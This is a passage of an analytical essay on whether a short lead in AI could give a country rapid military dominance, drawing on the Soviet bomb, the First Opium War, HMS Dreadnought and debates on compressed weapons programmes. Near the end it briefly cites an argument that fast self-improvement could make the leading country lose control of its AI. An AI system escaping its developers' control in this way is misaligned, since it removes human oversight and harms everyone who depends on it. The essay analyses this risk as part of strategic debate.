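| General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project | September 1945 | 1952–1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
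| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960–1965, if built in complete secrecy |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | About 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

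People who knew more secrets tended to give later dates for a Soviet bomb. Groves knew how hard the industrial work had been and how little uranium the Soviet Union had, but he did not allow for what Stalin could force his country to do. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, although he knew more about it than any other forecaster. The CIA had no agents inside the Soviet Union. Gordin adds that forecasters often failed to specify whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile. Many kept saying "five years" as the years passed.

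These errors matter for any plan to exploit a lead. A government that believed the CIA's estimate in September 1948 would have thought it probably had almost five years of monopoly left, when it had less than one.

The United States learned of the test because it had begun to sample the air for radioactive dust. On September 3 an American weather aircraft flying from Japan to Alaska collected suspicious particles on a paper filter. More American and British flights followed, and chemists worked out that the particles came from a recent plutonium explosion. Some senior officials still refused to believe it. A CIA memorandum dated September 20 repeated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950. Truman announced the test three days later. This surprised the Soviet leaders, who had kept quiet because they feared the news would provoke an attack before they had a stockpile.

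Unlike a nuclear test, an AI breakthrough would produce no fallout for rivals to detect. The Modern War Institute at West Point argues that neither side is likely to know when the other has reached superintelligence, and that even the country that built it might recognise it only gradually. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) is more optimistic about monitoring, because a superintelligence project would need huge computing centres and a lot of electricity, and rivals could also track where leading researchers went.

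Satellites can show that a country has built a large data centre, but not how capable the AI inside it is. Before the first Soviet nuclear test in August 1949, American intelligence similarly knew that a Soviet bomb project existed but not how close it was to success. With AI, there might never be a single clear event like that test to end the uncertainty. The leading country could then overestimate its advantage and attack too confidently, or a rival could panic over a lead that did not exist.

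### American superiority after 1949

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but not the American lead. In 1950 the United States had about 300 bombs and the Soviet Union about five. In 1962 the United States still had roughly seven times as many warheads, and the Soviet Union did not overtake it until the late 1970s. Until the mid-1950s, the Soviet Union also had few practical ways to deliver its bombs to the United States.

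The American lead in nuclear forces outlasted the monopoly, which weakens the case for citing the monopoly as proof that technological leads vanish quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States did, but took many more years to field a comparable force. American nuclear power was much greater in 1953, four years after the monopoly ended, than at any time during it. By analogy, a country that lost its lead in AI models might stay ahead for years in the weapons it had built with them.

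But the longer period also weakens Alexander's argument, because nuclear superiority did not automatically bring the United States victory in Korea. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Stalin's approval, and China, which had no nuclear weapons, entered the war that autumn. The United States fought for three years and accepted a ceasefire close to the original border. It never used its nuclear weapons, so the war does not show what they could have achieved, but the possibility of their use did not keep China out.

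Superiority also became less useful once the Soviet Union could strike back. pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection to nuclear war: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Historians usually date the remark to 1957, by which time the Soviet Union could have struck American cities. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the United States had its sevenfold advantage in warheads, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers. In return for the withdrawal of the Soviet missiles, he agreed not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey.

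## Two cases for comparison: the First Opium War and HMS Dreadnought

The nuclear monopoly, the Gulf War and the Iberian conquests entered the AI debate because in each, a side with better technology won quickly or looked able to. Cases chosen for that reason cannot show how often a technological lead brings quick victory. If five of 100 such leads had ended in rapid dominance, a writer who searched for rapid dominance would find those five and miss the other 95.

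The First Opium War and the battleship HMS Dreadnought support opposite conclusions about whether a technological lead brings rapid military dominance. The two cases differ greatly in the size of the lead and the strength of the opponent.

### Whether the conquests were cherry-picked

Kokotajlo anticipated the objection in his AI Impacts post. He accepts that history is full of great conquerors, such as Alexander the Great and Genghis Khan, who may just have been very talented or very lucky. But he doesn't believe that chance produced three of them at about the same time from one small part of Europe, with dozens of less successful conquerors after them. He also argues that the successes don't hide a large number of failures, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two biggest in the Americas and there was no other region like the Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed.

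This is a good reply to the suggestion that the conquistadors were merely lucky. Spain and Portugal clearly had some advantage around 1500 over many of the peoples they attacked. But Kokotajlo counts successful conquests rather than all attempts. The Portuguese failed at Aden and lost twice to Chinese fleets, and the Mapuche kept the Spaniards out of much of southern Chile. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated on the Mexican coast, landed in Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four survived.

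The three conquests also depended on much the same lead, that of Spain and Portugal over the peoples they met overseas, so as evidence about technological leads in general they are closer to one case than to three.

### Gunboats in China, 1839 to 1842

British merchants sold Indian opium in China, where it was illegal. In 1839 an imperial commissioner, Lin Zexu, seized and destroyed their stock at Canton (now Guangzhou), and by November the two countries were fighting. MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Hostilities*, an illustrated history of the war, describes the first battle, at Chuanbi near Canton. Two British sailing frigates fought 29 Chinese vessels, blew up one, sank or badly damaged several others, and had one man wounded.

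A larger fleet arrived in June 1840 with 16 warships, four armed steamers and about 4,000 fighting men. By 1842 reinforcements had raised the force to ten steamers and about 12,000 men, many of them Indian soldiers. This force was fighting an empire of roughly 400 million people.

The best-known steamer was the *Nemesis*, which the East India Company had ordered from a Liverpool shipyard. It had two paddle wheels and an almost entirely iron hull. Fully loaded, it needed only six feet of water, so it could chase war junks into shallows where large warships would run aground. Steamers could also move against wind and tide, so they towed the big sailing warships into range of Chinese forts. In its first battle, in January 1841, the *Nemesis* landed about 600 Indian troops, shelled the forts and blew up a junk with a rocket.

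British gunnery was also much better. The Victorian Web describes one attack in which the Chinese guns were inaccurate while every round from the *Nemesis* hit. That account probably exaggerates, but the losses leave little doubt that the gap was large.

| Battle | British losses | Chinese losses |
|---|---|---|
| Chuanbi, November 1839 | 1 wounded | At least 15 killed |
| Chuanbi, January 1841 | 38 wounded | 500 or more killed |
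| Pearl River, February–March 1841 | 1 killed, when his own gun misfired | About 500 killed |
| Ningbo, March 1842 | A few wounded | More than 400 killed |
| Zhapu, May 1842 | 10 killed, 50 wounded | 500–600 killed |
| Zhenjiang, July 1842 | 38 killed, 126 wounded | About 2,000 |
| Whole war, combat only | 69 killed, 451 wounded | 18,000–20,000 killed and wounded |

The figures for Chinese losses are mostly British estimates, and Chinese officials reported far lower numbers. After a fight near Macao in August 1840, they admitted to seven or eight dead, but British observers thought the real number was ten times that. Even if the British estimate of Chinese casualties for the war is twice the true figure, China had more than 17 casualties for each British one.

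Chinese soldiers often fought hard, but their courage made little difference to the result. At Zhapu and Zhenjiang, members of the dynasty's hereditary garrisons fought to the end, and many killed their families and themselves when the cities fell.

Zhenjiang lies 150 miles up the Yangtze, where the river meets the Grand Canal, the main route for shipping grain to Beijing. The viceroy at Nanjing compared the region to a throat. Once the British had taken Zhenjiang and brought their guns within range of Nanjing, they could cut the trade between southern and northern China, which gave them leverage the Portuguese never had over Bijapur with their ships. In August 1842 the Chinese government signed a treaty agreeing to open five ports, cede Hong Kong and pay an indemnity.

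The First Opium War supports the dominance argument more strongly than the other cases do. A small force defeated a vast empire with very few losses in battle, and without the help of an epidemic among the defenders or a large local army. The result also lasted, as the system of unequal treaties that began in 1842 survived until the Second World War.

### What the Opium War depended on

Britain had been industrialising for well over half a century when the war began, and its navy had centuries of experience fighting with heavy guns at sea. The *Nemesis* was new, but the fleet had won its first battle without any steamers. The new ships mainly extended the reach of an advantage Britain already had.

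Chinese attempts to copy British equipment show roughly how large Britain's lead was. Lin bought a British merchant ship, the *Cambridge*, and armed it, but the British destroyed it in February 1841. By 1842 Chinese foundries had copied British guns, and shipyards had built boats with paddle wheels that men inside turned by hand. The builders had seen steamers but had no industry that could make the engines. China did not open modern government shipyards to build steamships until the mid-1860s, more than 20 years after the war.

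Poor information made the Chinese response worse. Lin reported the first battle at Chuanbi and the defeat near Macao as victories. The emperor understood the danger only when the fleet approached Beijing in August 1840. He then dismissed Lin, and a few months later imprisoned Lin's successor for offering concessions. Better reporting would hardly have saved the Chinese junks, but as in the Gulf War, the weaker side's mistakes added to the effect of the stronger side's weapons.

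Disease did the British far more harm than the Chinese army did. According to MIT Visualizing Cultures, British hospitals recorded 5,329 admissions and 448 deaths in less than six months of 1840, and those deaths were more than six times the number killed in combat in the whole war. One Indian regiment of 560 men had only 50 fit for duty. In a rainstorm near Canton in May 1841, soaked muskets misfired, and villagers armed mostly with spears and farm tools surrounded a detachment of Indian troops until reinforcements rescued it. A longer campaign inland, away from the ships, would have exposed the army to more disease and more risk of its muskets failing in the rain.

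In the First Opium War, Britain wanted trade, money and an island. It did not try to conquer China, and the Qing dynasty ruled until 1912. Achieving even these limited aims took almost three years, partly because letters to London took months and both governments rejected a first settlement in 1841. The war is good evidence that a lead of several decades can let one country force terms on another. It does not show that Britain could have governed China, or that a short lead would have been enough to force the same terms.

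### What made HMS Dreadnought superior

The Royal Navy commissioned HMS Dreadnought in December 1906. Battleships of the time usually had four 12-inch guns and a mixture of smaller ones. Dreadnought had ten 12-inch guns and could fire eight of them to one side, twice as many as its rivals. Having one size of heavy gun also made aiming easier. Gunners corrected their aim by watching where the shells splashed, which was difficult when guns of several sizes were firing at once.

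Dreadnought was also the first battleship with turbine engines. It could sustain almost 21 knots, while older battleships typically managed 15 to 18 and risked a breakdown if they ran at full speed for long (Abbatiello 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*). The faster ship could choose whether to fight and at what distance.

The navy laid Dreadnought down in October 1905, launched it in February 1906 and had it in service only 14 months after starting construction. (Abbatiello mistakenly gives the launch date as the start of construction.) Admiral John Fisher, the head of the navy, saved time by using guns and turrets already finished for other ships. The American bunker-busting bomb of 1991 was quick to build for the same reason. But Britain did not complete the next three ships of the new type until 1908.

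An Italian engineer, Vittorio Cuniberti, had publicised the idea of an all-big-gun battleship in 1903, and the American, Italian and Japanese navies were planning their own. The United States laid down two in December 1906, the month Dreadnought entered service. Germany laid down its first four in 1907.

### The race with Germany

The totals below come from *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*, a list on Naval-History.Net that gives the year each navy completed its ships. They include battlecruisers, which had guns similar to those of battleships but were faster and had thinner armour.

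| Year | British ships completed | British total | German ships completed | German total | Other navies completing their first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1907 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1908 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | |
| 1909 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 4 | |
| 1910 | 3 | 10 | 1 | 5 | United States, Japan |
| 1911 | 4 | 14 | 6 | 11 | |
| 1912 | 11 | 25 | 5 | 16 | Austria-Hungary |
| 1913 | 2 | 27 | 1 | 17 | France, Italy |
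| 1914 | 7 | 34 | 5 | 22 | Russia |

The British figure for 1914 includes two ships built for Turkey, which Britain seized when war broke out. Totals ignore losses.

Britain's monopoly on dreadnoughts lasted about three years, and by the end of 1911 its lead over Germany had shrunk to three ships. By 1914 Germany was the second-ranked naval power, up from fifth in the 1906 edition of *Jane's Fighting Ships*, according to Ross (2004) in *Dreadnought*.

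The new design helped Germany catch up because it made older battleships obsolete, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. According to the BBC's *How the Dreadnought sparked the 20th Century's first arms race*, the ship "reset every navy almost to zero". Critics accused Fisher of throwing away Britain's greatest advantage. The accusation is only partly fair, because other navies were about to build such ships. If Britain had waited, its old fleet would have lost its value just as fast, and another country would have had the new ships first.

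Britain nevertheless stayed ahead, mainly by spending more. Germany's 1906 naval law provided for three large ships a year, and its 1908 law raised that to four. The British government had approved only two for 1908–1909, but after a public panic about German building it authorised eight for the following year. It had laid down all eight by May 1910, according to Weapons and Warfare, several with 13.5-inch guns that outclassed the original Dreadnought's. New taxes helped pay for them. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, writes that Germany could not raise money on the same scale and that the race "was decided almost as soon as it started". By his count, Britain entered the war with 45 of these large ships built or under construction and Germany with 26.

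The margin in the North Sea was smaller than the world totals suggest, since Britain also kept ships elsewhere. In March 1914 Winston Churchill, the navy minister, told Parliament that on April 1 there would be 25 British ships in home waters against 14 German ones (Hansard's *HC Deb 23 March 1914 vol 60 c52W* (1914)). That was still a comfortable lead, though the British figure included the Lord Nelson-class ships, which had only four 12-inch guns each.

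British wealth and shipyards explain that lead better than the three-year head start does. No one has identified any political gains from the head start. Germany kept its fleet and accepted no limit on it, and arms control talks failed. In a foreword to Skold (2023), *The Race with No Finish Line*, Phillip Karber points out that Britain won the battleship competition and war broke out anyway. Britain's naval superiority then let it blockade Germany, but the war lasted four years. Dreadnought itself missed the main naval battle, at Jutland in 1916, because it was being refitted.

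The Dreadnought case shows what happens to a three-year lead when the rival has comparable industry and the new technology doesn't speed up its own development. It does not refute the expectation that an AI lead would grow, because a battleship doesn't help its owner design the next one.

### Size of the lead and strength of the opponent

In the First Opium War, Britain was at least two decades ahead of China, which could not build a steam engine. When Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, it was about three years ahead of Germany, which had modern steelworks, shipyards and gunmakers. Britain quickly got its way with China but entered a costly naval race with Germany.

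The two differences are connected, because the time a country needs to catch up depends on what it can already make. Germany matched Dreadnought quickly because it only had to change the design of ships it was already building, while China would have needed new industries. The rival in the AI scenarios resembles Germany in 1906, but if Aschenbrenner is right, it could be in China's position within a few years.

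### Horowitz on how military innovations spread

The political scientist Michael Horowitz has studied military innovations more systematically, including the all-big-gun battleship and the aircraft carrier. He offers a theory of when the first country to adopt an innovation keeps its advantage, but not a count of how often it does.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, describes adoption capacity theory, which holds that how fast an innovation spreads depends on how much money it takes and how far an armed force must reorganise to use it. If both requirements are low, rivals adopt it quickly and the first mover gains little, but if either is high, the advantage can last. Technology with commercial uses usually spreads faster than purely military technology, because companies have their own reasons to develop it.

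A publisher's summary of his book, carried by the bookseller Akademika, says that expensive innovations tend to favour rich states, while those that demand great organisational change can hurt them. Dreadnought fits the first pattern well. It was expensive, but navies that already had battleships could use it without much reorganisation, so it spread among the great powers and favoured the richest. Steamships in China show a limit of the commercial rule. Merchants were using steam widely by 1840, but that did not help China, which lacked the industry to copy it.

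The country that invents a technology may also benefit less from it than a rival does. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but at first valued it mainly for planes that could spot targets for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, turned it into a floating airfield whose planes could attack targets directly. Horowitz gives a similar example from the mid-19th century, when the European powers all had railways, rifles and the telegraph, but Prussia was the first to combine them effectively. He allows that nuclear weapons may be an exception, because their destructive power matters much more than how an army organises itself to use them.

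In an exchange published by H-Diplo, a forum for historians and political scientists, other scholars challenged part of his evidence. They reported that his statistical results on the spread of suicide terrorism no longer supported the theory once they had corrected problems in the research design. They still agreed that organisational difficulties can slow the spread of innovations, and had found this themselves for drones.

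Horowitz applies the theory to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and his forecast depends on how the technology develops. If military systems stay close to commercial ones, they should spread quickly and leave the leader little advantage. If they depend on secret military research, or on computing power that only the richest countries can afford, the leader could keep its advantage for longer. Running a trained system takes far less computing power than creating it, so a rival that stole one could avoid much of the cost of development.

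## Whether AI would shorten the steps that took years

The United States took about 20 years to design, test and build the weapons it used in the 1991 Gulf War and to train the soldiers who used them. Writers who expect AI to bring rapid dominance can reasonably reply that superintelligent systems would speed up building a force as well as inventing its weapons. If AI ran the laboratories, test ranges, factories and training schools, a force that once took 20 years to build might take two, and past build-ups would be a poor guide to how long the next one would take.

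### The arithmetic of compression

A lead of one to three years becomes a gap of 20 to 30 years only if technology advances roughly 7 to 30 times as fast as it used to (20 years divided by three, and 30 divided by one). *Situational Awareness* forecasts a century of military progress in less than a decade, which implies a speed-up of more than tenfold. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers what would happen once AI outperformed humans on most tasks. More than half of the respondents saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within the next five years.

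| Lead in AI | Gap in technology at ten times the old pace | Speed-up needed for a 20-year gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 7 times |
| 2 years | 20 years | 10 times |
| 1 year | 10 years | 20 times |
| 6 months | 5 years | 40 times |
| 3 months | 2½ years | 80 times |

At a tenfold speed-up, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old rate, which is the gap that Aschenbrenner sees in the Gulf War. A one-year lead would equal only 10 years. For a six-month lead to reach even 20 years, progress would have to be 40 times as fast as before.

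A rival that speeds up later, but by just as much, stays the same number of years behind. Suppose two countries follow the same path at ten times the old pace, but one is two years behind the other. At any moment, the leader's technology is 20 years of ordinary progress ahead, yet the rival reaches each level only two years later. If the leader's progress keeps accelerating, as it does in *AI 2027*, the technological gap widens further. But this gap is between designs, and the leader gains a military advantage only when it has turned its designs into a fielded force.

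### An illustrative 20-year programme

The time it takes to field a new kind of force depends heavily on the slowest steps. In an example with invented numbers, a country needs 20 years, and each step begins when the last one ends.

| Step | Old pace | Everything ten times faster | Uneven speed-ups | Research ten times faster, the rest five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and design | 6 years | 0.6 | 0.6 (10 times faster) | 0.6 |
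| Testing | 4 years | 0.4 | 1.3 (3 times) | 0.8 |
| Production | 6 years | 0.6 | 3.0 (2 times) | 1.2 |
| Training | 4 years | 0.4 | 2.7 (1.5 times) | 0.8 |
| Total | 20 years | 2 years | About 7.6 years | 3.4 years |

With uneven speed-ups, the whole programme goes only about 2.6 times as fast, even though research goes ten times as fast. Making research instantaneous would save seven more months. To finish within three years, the country would have to do the testing, production and training almost six times as fast as before. Real programmes overlap their steps, which would shorten all of these totals.

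Slow production would delay the leader's advantage without necessarily removing it. If the rival is two years behind in AI and also needs 7.6 years for production, its new force would arrive two years after the leader's, and the leader might have a large advantage in between. But the rival would have more than seven years, instead of two, to steal the designs, prepare countermeasures or attack.

### Research and testing

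The compression argument has its best evidence in the research and design step. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares three AI results with what an analyst would have expected from earlier trends. In predicting protein shapes, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. The AI system AlphaFold soon reached an accuracy that, at that rate, would have taken until the 2070s. An AI weather model runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations. AI also identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, while researchers had been finding about 2,500 a year.

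Like the conquests of Mexico and Peru, these cases were chosen for their success. They are also problems that can largely be solved on a computer, without building anything. Generous and colleagues expect AI to be especially useful where an answer is easy to check, such as a new method of factoring large numbers, which could break codes. Checking such a method takes minutes, but engineers have to build a new aircraft before they know how it performs in bad weather.

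Better simulations could replace some tests, but relying on an untested weapon is risky, and rushing development has caused delays in the past. The United States ordered THAAD, a missile defence system, in 1992. Its early tests failed repeatedly, which the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control, and the first system entered service only in 2008. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a study by a former Army aviation officer, gives this example and several others, including the Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter that flew a year after the Navy awarded the contract but needed six more years to be cleared for operations.

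Cheap weapons can be tested and approved much faster. Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, and it has since done so in as little as two weeks. The pressure of war, not superintelligence, made the process at least 25 times faster. A soldier told Steckler that if something goes wrong, "we simply stop using it." An army can do that with a small drone, but not with its only defence against nuclear missiles.

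### Factories and robots

Kokotajlo accepts that production would be a bottleneck but thinks superintelligence could ease it very quickly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, he described companies with superintelligent AI buying car factories and converting them to build robots. At first they would hire many people, and the AI would guide even unskilled workers through each task by phone. The robots would then build more factories and more robots.

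He starts from how quickly countries converted their industries during the Second World War and guesses that superintelligence could do it about five times as fast. Some industrialists already build factories much faster than their competitors, so he sees no sign that humans have reached the limit. When the interviewer asked how much lobbying, regulation and slow adoption would delay the conversion, he replied, "Enormously. That's why it takes a whole year in AI 2027."

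President Roosevelt called for 50,000 military aircraft a year in May 1940, and American factories first exceeded that number in 1943. At five times the speed, the same expansion would take about seven months. The last column of the illustrative table applies a fivefold speed-up to everything except research and gives 3.4 years, slightly longer than the longest lead in the argument. Kokotajlo's guess implies less than 3.4 years, because wartime production was already much faster than the peacetime pace in the first column. If he is right, a lead of two or three years might be enough.

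The guess that AI would shorten these steps is the weak point of the argument, because no one has observed a superintelligence running a factory. Good management can remove idle time and bad decisions, but new mines, machine tools and power stations also take time to build. In 2023 the Pentagon started Replicator, an initiative to deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. It had delivered hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. A small firm moved faster with the LUCAS attack drone, which was in combat less than a year after the firm won its contract. Its engineers had copied an Iranian drone, so they began with a proven design, as the builders of the GBU-28 bomb did in 1991.

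The country that leads in AI may not be the one that can build fastest. Chinese drones make up 90% of the American commercial market, according to Steckler, and American manufacturers depend on China for batteries and rare earth minerals. Aschenbrenner himself points out that China added about as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. An American lead in designing weapons might therefore matter less if China could manufacture its own versions sooner.

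### Assimilation

An armed force still has to absorb a weapon after it is built. Many of the senior security officials whom OpenAI researchers interviewed for *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, told the researchers that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process" rather than on the technology. He compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

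Steckler describes a warship captain who put off installing an AI-based software update in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis off Yemen, because he was unsure about using it in combat. His caution was sensible, and a more capable AI would not have removed the reason for it, because someone would still have had to test the update and train the crew to rely on it first.

Software can spread quickly when it fits into work that people already do. The Maven system, which the Pentagon has been developing since 2017, uses AI to help analysts find targets. An American official said that Maven raised the number of targets analysts could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding the language model Claude raised the number to 5,000. American forces then struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran. Steckler argues that the higher pace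 did not bring strategic success and left the American way of fighting largely unchanged.

AI could also remove the need for some training. A human drone pilot in Ukraine needs about three months to become minimally effective, whereas a company could copy a capable AI pilot onto a million drones at once. This is a good reason to expect training to speed up by more than the factor of 1.5 in the illustrative example. Much of the work would shift to testing, because any fault in the AI pilot would be copied too. In August 2026, most drones in Ukraine still depended on human pilots, and vision software small enough to run on a drone performed about 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

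The political scientist Jeffrey Ding is the best-known proponent of the view that countries gain more from spreading a technology widely than from inventing it. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of power* (2023) examines how armed forces adopted electricity, which, like AI, has uses in almost every industry. Observers in the 1890s expected electric rays that would destroy armies. The important uses were radio, searchlights, aiming guns and, above all, making factories more productive, and they took decades to spread. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took another 15 years to adopt it fully, partly because senior officers thought it would weaken their authority at sea.

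On this evidence, Ding and Dafoe think that even forecasts of a military transformation by AI within ten to twenty years are too early. Electricity may be a poor guide to the speed of AI, though, because AI may be able to plan the rebuilding of a factory and teach its workers, which an electric motor could not do. Ding and Dafoe caution that they studied a single case and that some AI systems can act on their own. Their second finding is that Britain, with its strong electrical industry, gained far more from military electricity than Russia did, even though Russia's navy nearly kept up with Britain's in submarines. Even if AI brings change quickly, a country with more engineers, data centres and factories would likewise have an advantage in putting AI to military use, including AI that it had copied.

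### Cyberattack as a faster route

Hacking avoids most of these delays, since an attacker can copy software instantly and doesn't need a new factory to use it. It is the most likely way for a lead of months to matter militarily.

During 2026, AI systems found flaws in widely used software much faster than its maintainers could fix them. The number of recorded flaws more than doubled from the previous year, and maintainers had fixed only a small fraction of those on one long public list of flaws found by AI. Attackers exploited only a small share of all recorded flaws, but that share stayed about the same as the total grew, so the number they exploited probably grew too.

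To cripple an armed force, a cyberattacker has to find software flaws, get into networks that are often cut off from the internet, stay hidden, and make many attacks work on the same day. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that cyberattacks have rarely had a very large effect, even in wars between countries skilled at them. That record comes mostly from human hackers, so it is weaker evidence about what superintelligence could do.

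The backlog of repairs also makes the leader vulnerable. The leader can fix its own military systems first, but its power companies, hospitals and suppliers must install the fixes too. A rival six months behind could find many of the same flaws six months later. If the leader had used its advantage in the meantime, it could expect the rival to retaliate against any systems still unrepaired.

A rival could also steal the AI itself by hacking. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach the second or third level, while only the fifth would stop a determined effort by a powerful state. Kokotajlo said in the 80,000 Hours interview that security staff at these companies have told him China has probably penetrated the companies already. Stealing a model would not give China the data centres to run it on the same scale, but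 the theft could end a lead in AI before the leader had built anything with the AI.

### Finding submarines and hiding them

A leader that overcame all these delays would still face a rival that could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could probably find and disable these weapons before the rival used them. Pruet and colleagues find the threat to submarines, which carry the weapons that are hardest to find, plausible enough to use as their opening example. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times as fast from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the 12 planned American Columbia-class submarines had made its first deployment. Engineers are working on detectors that could pick up the faint magnetic trace of a metal hull. AI might help by finding better superconducting materials, although no such breakthrough had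 been confirmed when the paper appeared.

Slow construction would hurt a country that learned its submarines had become visible, because the country could not replace them in time. Generous and colleagues write that the first Columbia-class submarine takes from 2020 to 2031 to build, and that even modest changes to a warhead typically take about ten years. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including designs that the United States developed but never deployed, though they acknowledge that this could start an arms race.

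The attacker would also have to build sensors across whole oceans and weapons close enough to strike every submarine and mobile launcher at almost the same moment, and it would need a way to deal with any missiles that survived. It could not rehearse the attack against the real target. Strategic Air Command learned how poor its crews were from a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, but a country that found faults in its plan during a real disarming strike would already be in a nuclear war.

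AI would also help the side that hides. The Modern War Institute describes underwater drones that imitate the sound and movement of a missile submarine, so the searcher has to follow dozens of false targets. AI could also insert fake images into satellite data or corrupt the systems that process it. Some of these countermeasures would be much quicker to produce than a new submarine. The institute expects any decisive lead in this contest to be brief and hard for either side to measure.

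The side hiding its weapons has the easier task, because only a few of them need to survive. According to Patell and Guest (2026) in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the attacker must reduce the expected harm from retaliation below an unacceptable level. This would take several demanding technical achievements at once, and they consider it far from clear that it will be possible. The political scientist James Fearon goes further, arguing that countermeasures could defeat such attacks and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome those countermeasures.

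One answer is that nobody can know the limits of what a mind far beyond our own could do. Rendall and colleagues compare humans speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. This argument is a reason to be uncertain about the limits of superintelligence, but it doesn't support a particular forecast, such as a disarming strike within two years. A cautious government with an AI lead would also need much more than a possibility of success before it risked its own cities.

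### Attack before the lead matures

Stalin answered the American nuclear monopoly by building his own bomb, but a rival in AI might attack before the leading country could use its advantage. Pruet and colleagues consider whether a country that expects to remain behind should attack the leader's AI programme. If the benefits of AI arrive gradually, the country would lose more by attacking than by accepting second place. But if a small improvement in AI would suddenly bring decisive power, attacking early becomes much more attractive. So the more a rival's government believes the compression argument, the less likely it is to give the leading country the time it needs.

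The rival could bribe staff, sabotage power supplies, hack the data centres or fire missiles at them. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that it would go as far as war. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail, and the United States and China, the leading AI countries, both have nuclear weapons. But they add that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962, and that a visible leap in AI could frighten a government into taking a similar risk.

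The leader could try to calm its rival by promising not to use its advantage to destroy other countries. Patell and Guest argue that such a promise would be hard to believe, because breaking it later could bring enormous gains and the government that made it might be out of office by then. They think it could still help if the rival was unsure whether a decisive strategic advantage was possible, since a little reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

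### How large a lead would have to be

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that AI will reach some threshold at which it defeats anything weaker. They picture AI progress as a series of numbered capability levels. AI at level 30 might give a country complete dominance over a rival at level 15 but little advantage over one at level 29. In that case, a country would need a large lead to dominate its rivals.

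They give several reasons why that may be hard. If each improvement costs more than the last, the leader pays for discoveries that its followers can copy cheaply, for instance by training their own models on the answers the leader's model gives customers. Theft and sabotage would reduce the lead further. The main objection is that AI might begin to improve itself so quickly that it went from level 15 to level 30 in a few months. They reply that such speed would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

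That reply shows why a race might end badly for the winner, but it does not show that the gap between the two countries' AI systems would stay small. The possibility of very fast improvement therefore remains the best argument that a short lead would bring dominance. The two philosophers call their own case inconclusive.

The American lead is at the short end of the range used in these arguments. At the end of 2026, the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest publicly available American models. Leading laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap could be larger. Anthropic estimates a six- to 18-month lead for Mythos, which would equal five to 15 years of earlier technological progress if the pace were ten times as fast. Even a 20-year lead would require progress 13 to 40 times as fast.

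China's government does not yet seem intent on racing to superintelligence, according to Rendall and colleagues, so the gap might shrink if that changed. Its military is already seeking AI for command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), which examined thousands of requests the military sent to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs. China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the military competition as a race to get AI from experiment into trusted use. A country with a better model could still be six months behind in that race.
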